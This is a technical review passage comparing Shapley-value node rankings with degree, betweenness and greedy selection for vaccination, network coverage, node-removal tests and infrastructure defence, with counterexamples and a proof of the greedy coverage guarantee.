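The three bridge nodes are an excellent place for doses, but giving them the whole divisible budget works poorly in the security diffusion game. Under the main simulations' settings for a network of 40 nodes, the defender divides 400 units of resource and the time limit is 40. If the bridge nodes get all the resource, the attacker takes an unprotected clique of ten in about 35 units of time. Under the Uniform rule, the attacker captures only two nodes before time runs out.

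An immune node protects its neighbours for as long as the outbreak lasts. In the security diffusion game, a bridge node with 133 units of resource holds out for 143 units of time if the attacker has captured one of its neighbours, but for 16 if the attacker has captured nine. The resource also does not slow captures elsewhere, and with a short time limit those early captures make up most of the loss.

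The studies also measure losses differently, which widens the gap. A vaccination study averages over random starting points, so a rule can do well even if it leaves a few small groups exposed. An attacker who chooses where to start looks for those groups. This helps explain why Low rules sometimes did well in the security diffusion game, even though giving the first doses of a vaccine to the least connected people would usually waste them.

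Another difference is that Waniek and colleagues computed each centrality score only once, before dividing the budget. It isn't obvious how to recalculate the scores when every node gets a share, because no node leaves the network. A defender could allocate the budget in small instalments and recompute the best attack after each one, but that is closer to direct optimisation than to a centrality rule.

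Simulations could separate these causes by changing one feature at a time. One version would combine a steered attacker with a few immune nodes, and another would combine random spread with a divisible resource. If betweenness did well in the first version and badly in the second, full immunity would be the main reason for the disagreement. Both versions should include the Shapley degree and the score of Saxena and colleagues, and should recalculate every measure on the same schedule.

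## Coverage and removal tests: does a high Shapley score pick the best group of nodes?

A health service with three doses of vaccine has to choose three nodes, and the quickest way is to take the three with the highest Shapley scores. Researchers have tested this shortcut by counting how many nodes the chosen group reaches (a coverage test) or by deleting the group and measuring the damage to the network (a removal test). Both tests can show whether high-scoring nodes are effective as a group.

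### Covering half a network

Dharmawan and colleagues generated random graphs of 50 to 100 nodes in which each pair of nodes had a 5 per cent chance of being linked. They took the three nodes with the highest Shapley degree, counted the nodes in or adjacent to that group, and compared the count with that of the best possible group of three, which they found by trying every group. The top-ranked nodes covered 93 per cent as many nodes as the best three on average, and 81 per cent in the worst case. When coverage included nodes up to two links away, these figures were 92 and 78 per cent. Choosing the three nodes with the highest ordinary degree worked about as well.

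On three real networks, the Shapley degree needed clearly fewer nodes than the other methods to cover half the network. The table shows the number each method needed.

| Network | Degree | Shapley degree | Shapley score, reach of three links | Shapley score, two chosen neighbours needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European roads | 233 | 134 | 131 | 544 |
| Facebook pages of TV shows | 286 | 134 | 2 | 902 |
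| Cora (citations between papers) | 496 | 99 | 26 | 995 |

On Cora, which has about 3,000 papers, ranking by degree took five times as many nodes, probably because heavily cited papers in the same field share many neighbours, so each one adds little to the others. Neighbours with few other links count most towards a node's Shapley degree, so the nodes in a group chosen by that measure share fewer neighbours.

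Dharmawan and colleagues measured the ratios of about 0.9 only on the random graphs, though the abstract gives the impression that they hold on the real networks too. Nobody can try every group of 99 papers out of the 3,000 in Cora, so the best group might be much smaller than 99. Degree is also a weak baseline because it ignores overlap.

The road network shows that a Shapley ranking can favour nodes whose coverage overlaps heavily. Extending the reach from one link to three should greatly reduce the number of nodes needed to cover half the network, but it falls only from 134 to 131. The 134 nodes chosen for a reach of one link must cover considerably more than half the network within three links. The top nodes for a reach of three links are probably close together and cover the same places repeatedly. Dharmawan and colleagues also found that with about 600 chosen nodes, coverage sometimes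 fell as the reach grew. A fixed group's coverage can't fall as the reach grows, so the ranking for the longer reach must have produced a worse group than the ranking for the shorter one.

The figures in the last column may not come from true Shapley values. Dharmawan and colleagues' printed algorithm gives a node 1/(1 + d) for covering itself, whereas Michalak and colleagues' formula gives k/(1 + d), capped at 1. With k = 2 on the path a–b–c, the printed algorithm's scores add up to 5/3 instead of 3.

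### A guarantee that belongs to a different method

Dharmawan and colleagues also state, incorrectly, that the top-ranked nodes always reach at least 63 per cent of the best possible coverage. This would be remarkable for such a simple ranking, because no fast method can guarantee more on every network unless P = NP. The following counterexample, which is new to this report, disproves the claim.

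Suppose a hub has 20 neighbours, each with four leaves of its own, and a separate star has seven leaves. The defender can choose one node.

| Node | Shapley degree | Nodes covered |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of the separate star | 3.63 | 8 |
| Hub | 3.38 | 21 |
| Each neighbour of the hub | 2.21 | 6 |

The centre of the star has the highest score but covers only 38 per cent as many nodes as the hub. Each leaf of the star has only one link, so the centre gets half the credit for covering it. Each of the hub's neighbours has five links, so six nodes share the credit for covering it and the hub gets one sixth. Four of the other shares go to leaves that no sensible defender would choose. The Shapley value averages over coalitions of every size, and these leaves share credit with the hub in large coalitions, but they are irrelevant when the defender can choose only one node.

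The example also works in a connected network. Adding a link between one of the star's leaves and one of the outer leaves lowers the star centre's score to 3.46, which is still above the hub's. It works for more than one choice too, since three copies of the network give the same 38 per cent for three choices. In larger networks the ratio can be lower. If the hub has 200 neighbours with 18 leaves each and the star has 20 leaves, the star's centre still scores higher (10.05 against 10.00) but covers only 10 per cent as many nodes as the hub. As the networks grow, the ratio can fall as close to zero as we like, so no fixed percentage, however small, can replace the 63 per cent guarantee.

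Dharmawan and colleagues attribute the guarantee to Suri and Narahari's *Determining the Top-k Nodes in Social Networks using the Shapley Value* (2008), which does not prove it. Suri and Narahari proved that finding the best group is NP-hard, and quoted the 63 per cent result for the older greedy selection method. For their own method, they only conjectured that each node it picks adds nearly as much as the best available node, and they left a formal study of the guarantee to future work. The counterexample also refutes this conjecture, and it works with their slightly different count, which includes only nodes adjacent to the group. By that count, the star's centre scores 7 and covers 7 nodes, while the hub scores 4 and covers 20.

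### Why greedy selection has the guarantee

Greedy selection repeatedly adds the node that covers the most uncovered nodes until the group is full. In the counterexample, it picks the hub first.

Suppose the best group of m nodes covers B nodes, and the greedy group so far covers g. Adding the whole of the best group would raise coverage to at least B, so its m members would together add at least B − g. At least one of them must therefore add (B − g)/m or more by itself. The greedy choice adds at least as much as that node, so every step removes at least 1/m of the remaining shortfall. After m steps,

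$$\text{coverage}\;\ge\;\left[1-\left(1-\frac1m\right)^{m}\right]B$$

The guarantee is 100 per cent for one node, 75 per cent for two and 70 per cent for three, and it falls towards 1 − 1/e, about 63 per cent, as the number of chosen nodes, m, grows. It holds for a network of any size, as *Submodularity In Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) points out.

The argument requires the count to be submodular, meaning that nodes never add more together than the sum of what each adds alone. Coverage is submodular when one chosen neighbour is enough to cover a node, but not when a node needs two. On the path a–b–c, for example, the two ends cover one node each alone and three together. This contradicts Dharmawan and colleagues, who say that the property carries over to the two-neighbour case.

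Without this property, greedy selection can fail badly too. Suppose nodes a and c share 100 neighbours, there are no other links, and a node outside the chosen group is covered only if at least two of its neighbours are chosen. Together a and c cover all 102 nodes. But any single node covers only itself, so the greedy method breaks a tie among all 102 and will probably pick a shared neighbour. Its best next choice is then another shared neighbour, because the two together also cover a and c, for a total of four nodes.

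The Shapley ranking finds the best pair here, since a and c score 16.7 each and the shared neighbours 0.69. This supports Suri and Narahari's argument that their method, unlike greedy selection, doesn't need a submodular count. But the ranking has no guarantee either. With two copies of the network, four nodes tie for the top score, and four of the six possible pairs take one node from each copy and cover only those two nodes.

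### Choosing nodes that don't overlap

Suri and Narahari experimented on a network of 8,361 physicists, with links between co-authors. For groups of 5 to 90 people, the Shapley ranking reached more co-authors than the degree ranking did. Suri and Narahari didn't compare either ranking with greedy selection.

A year later, Narayanam warned in *Determining Top-k Nodes in Social Networks using Shapley Value* (2009) that the top-ranked nodes may be clustered. In a 15-node example, the four highest-scoring nodes are all in one part of the network. To avoid this, Narayanam goes down the ranking and chooses nodes that are spread over the network. The table shows how many of the 15 nodes each method reached.

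| Nodes chosen | Greedy | Shapley ranking, spread out | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 12 | 12 | 8 |
| 7 | 15 | 15 | 13 |

The adjusted Shapley ranking almost matches greedy selection, while the degree ranking needs 14 nodes to reach all 15. But the degree ranking was not adjusted to spread the nodes out, so we can't tell from this example how much of the improvement comes from that adjustment and how much from the Shapley value.

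Dhamal, Meghlan and Narahari (2014), in *Cooperative Game Theoretic Solution Concepts for top-k Problems*, collect several adjustments of this kind and list vaccination among the possible uses. A defender can skip the neighbours of nodes already chosen, or reduce those neighbours' scores. The most thorough option is to recompute the Shapley values after each choice, averaging only over orders in which the chosen nodes arrive first. Recomputing fixes the problem in the example with two copies. Once a is in the group, each of its neighbours needs only c, or a place in the group itself, so c's score rises to about 50 and c is chosen next. Recomputing can't help in the counterexample with the hub, because the first choice is already wrong.

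Adamczewski, Matejczyk and Michalak (2014) ran a larger comparison in *How good is the Shapley value-based approach to the influence maximization problem?* They used each method to pick between 2 and 30 per cent of a network's nodes as starting points for a spreading process, then simulated how far the process went. A greedy method produced the best groups on every data set, for every group size and under both spreading models. One of their Shapley methods removes a chosen node and its neighbours and reduces the scores of the remaining nodes. It was slightly better than the plain Shapley ranking under one model and about equal under the other. On larger networks it was substantially better than a degree ranking with a similar discount. This comparison is fairer evidence for the Shapley value than one with plain degree.

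A Shapley ranking is a reasonable shortcut for coverage when a defender has no time for a slower method. But greedy selection is feasible on networks of thousands of nodes, and for ordinary coverage it is proven to achieve at least a fixed fraction of the best possible result.

### Removing nodes from supply networks

In a removal test, the defender looks for the nodes whose loss would harm the network most. *An Edge-Based Shapley Value for Supply Chain Network Analysis* applies the test to seven artificial supply networks of 6 to 15 nodes. Goods travel along fixed routes, and a coalition is worth the total value of the routes that lie entirely inside it, with a discount for costly routes. A node's score is its Shapley value in this game. The test removes the top-scoring nodes together and records the percentage of supply value left. The last column is a new calculation from the published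 results.

| Ranking | One node removed | Two removed | Three removed | Three removed, leaving out the serial chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge-based Shapley value | 15.7 | 13.5 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Degree | 34.0 | 14.9 | 11.9 | 5.1 |
| Betweenness | 29.5 | 18.5 | 15.5 | 9.3 |
| Random | 50.7 | 32.8 | 27.3 | 31.9 |

With three nodes removed, the Shapley ranking does better than degree only because of one network. Over the other six networks, degree does better. The exception is a chain of six nodes in which removing one node, presumably one end of the chain, destroys every route. The ends of a chain have the fewest links and do not lie between any other nodes, so degree and betweenness both rank them last. Even the random ranking happened to pick a node whose removal destroyed every route.

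Overlap also causes problems when nodes are removed. In a network with five layers of suppliers, removing the top node by Shapley score leaves 25.4 per cent of the value, and removing the next two destroys nothing more. Those two score highly because they matter in many coalitions, but most of those coalitions include the top node, which has already been removed. Removing the two nodes with the highest degree instead destroys all the value.

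According to the study, averaging over coalitions helps when some nodes have already been lost. Its test removed nodes at random and compared each ranking of the intact network with the importance of the surviving nodes. With 10 per cent of nodes gone, the average rank correlation was 0.821 for the Shapley ranking and 0.819 for a much simpler score, the value lost when a node is removed from the intact network. On the most complex network, the Shapley ranking's advantage over the simpler score was at most 0.016. The correlation for betweenness was only 0.342, so nearly all of the Shapley ranking's advantage over betweenness comes from using the supply routes rather than from averaging.

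Betweenness ranks nodes better than the Shapley score when damage is measured as the loss of network efficiency, the average of one divided by distance over all pairs of nodes. For each network, the study ranked the nodes by how much efficiency fell when each was removed alone. Betweenness correlated more strongly with this ranking than the Shapley score did on six of the seven networks, and the average correlations were 0.88 for betweenness and 0.45 for the Shapley score.

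One of the networks has a source, a sink and a single node that connects its two halves. No goods can flow if any of the three is missing, so all three have the same Shapley score. But ranking the seven nodes by loss of efficiency puts the connecting node first and the source last.

Both results follow from how the scores are built. The Shapley score uses the same supply values as the test on which it outperforms the other scores, and betweenness and efficiency both depend on shortest paths. A score tends to do best on the objective it was built from, so a defender should choose the objective before comparing scores. Which characteristic function is used matters more here than whether the score is a Shapley value.

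### Why reach and damage are only proxies for defence

The nodes that reach furthest aren't always the best ones to protect. In *Fundamental difference between superblockers and superspreaders in networks*, Radicchi and Castellano (2016) searched 51 real networks for the nodes whose removal best breaks up the network and for the best nodes from which to start a spreading process. The two groups had few nodes in common, and the nodes that best break up a network were often worse starting points than nodes chosen at random.

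The difference appears even in tiny networks. Holme (2017), in *Three faces of node importance in network epidemiology*, calculated exact results for all connected networks of three to seven nodes. In one with six nodes and eight links, if the disease spreads fast enough, the best two people to infect, the best two to vaccinate and the best two to monitor for early warning are three separate pairs. Across the networks, the best choices for spreading and vaccination differed most, and the best choices for all three aims were more similar when the infection rate was low.

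In a coverage test, the centres of the ten-node star and the ten-node wheel both get a perfect result, although putting the whole budget on the centre works well only on the star. A removal test distinguishes the two networks because removing the centre breaks the star into single nodes but leaves the wheel's rim connected.

Removal tests can also mislead, because the nodes whose loss does the most damage aren't always the best ones to protect. Church and Scaparra (2005), in *Protecting Critical Assets*, give an example with four towns, each with a facility that serves it. The defender can protect two facilities, and the attacker destroys the other two. People in a town without a facility then travel to the nearest one left, and the loss is the total distance they travel. Losing facilities 1 and 3 does the most damage, with a loss of 10. If the defender protects those two, the attacker destroys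 2 and 4, for a loss of 9. Protecting 1 and 2 instead limits the loss to 4.

Church and Scaparra also proved that the best defence must include at least one site from the worst attack, since otherwise that attack remains possible. The same reasoning applies to the security diffusion game, where resource on a node delays an attack only if the attacker captures that node. A defender can therefore use a removal test to find where some of the protection must go, but not where all of it should go.

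Protecting every line in the worst attack can leave larger losses than the best defence. Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2006), in *Defending Critical Infrastructure*, studied a test power grid with 69 lines, in which the attacker can cut four lines and the defender can protect eight. Without protection, the worst attack costs about $915,000 an hour in lost supply. The best defence reduces this to $421,000 while protecting only two of the four lines in that attack. A defender who protects all four, and places the other four protections as well as possible, still loses $538,000 an hour, almost 28 per cent more than with the best defence.

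Brown and colleagues object to priority lists because the best group of three on a list is always the best group of two plus one more node. For example, a town would keep one bomb-disposal truck in the centre, but would keep two trucks in two quite different places. This objection applies to any ranking, including greedy selection and rankings that the defender recalculates after each choice.

Greedy selection also loses its guarantee when the aim is to limit the damage from the most damaging attack. In one of Church and Scaparra's examples, with 15 facilities and an attacker who destroys four, protecting the best single site reduces the total distance by about 8,000 units, while protecting the best pair reduces it by about 31,600, nearly four times as much. This reduction is therefore not submodular, and a defender who chooses one site at a time may miss the best pair.

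Choosing nodes by Shapley score can still give a good group to protect. In the row of four cliques of ten nodes from the vaccination examples, the three nodes with the highest Shapley degrees are always at the ends of the links between cliques. With those three immune, a random outbreak infects 10.8 nodes on average, allowing for a tie for third place. The average is 11.3 with the top three by degree immune and 8.6 with the best group of three. These figures are new calculations.

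A more direct test would use the security diffusion game itself. A network of 20 nodes has only 1,140 groups of three. For each group, a program could divide the whole budget equally among its members, compute the optimal attack and count the nodes lost. Ranking the groups by nodes lost would show how good a choice the three nodes with the highest Shapley values are for defence.
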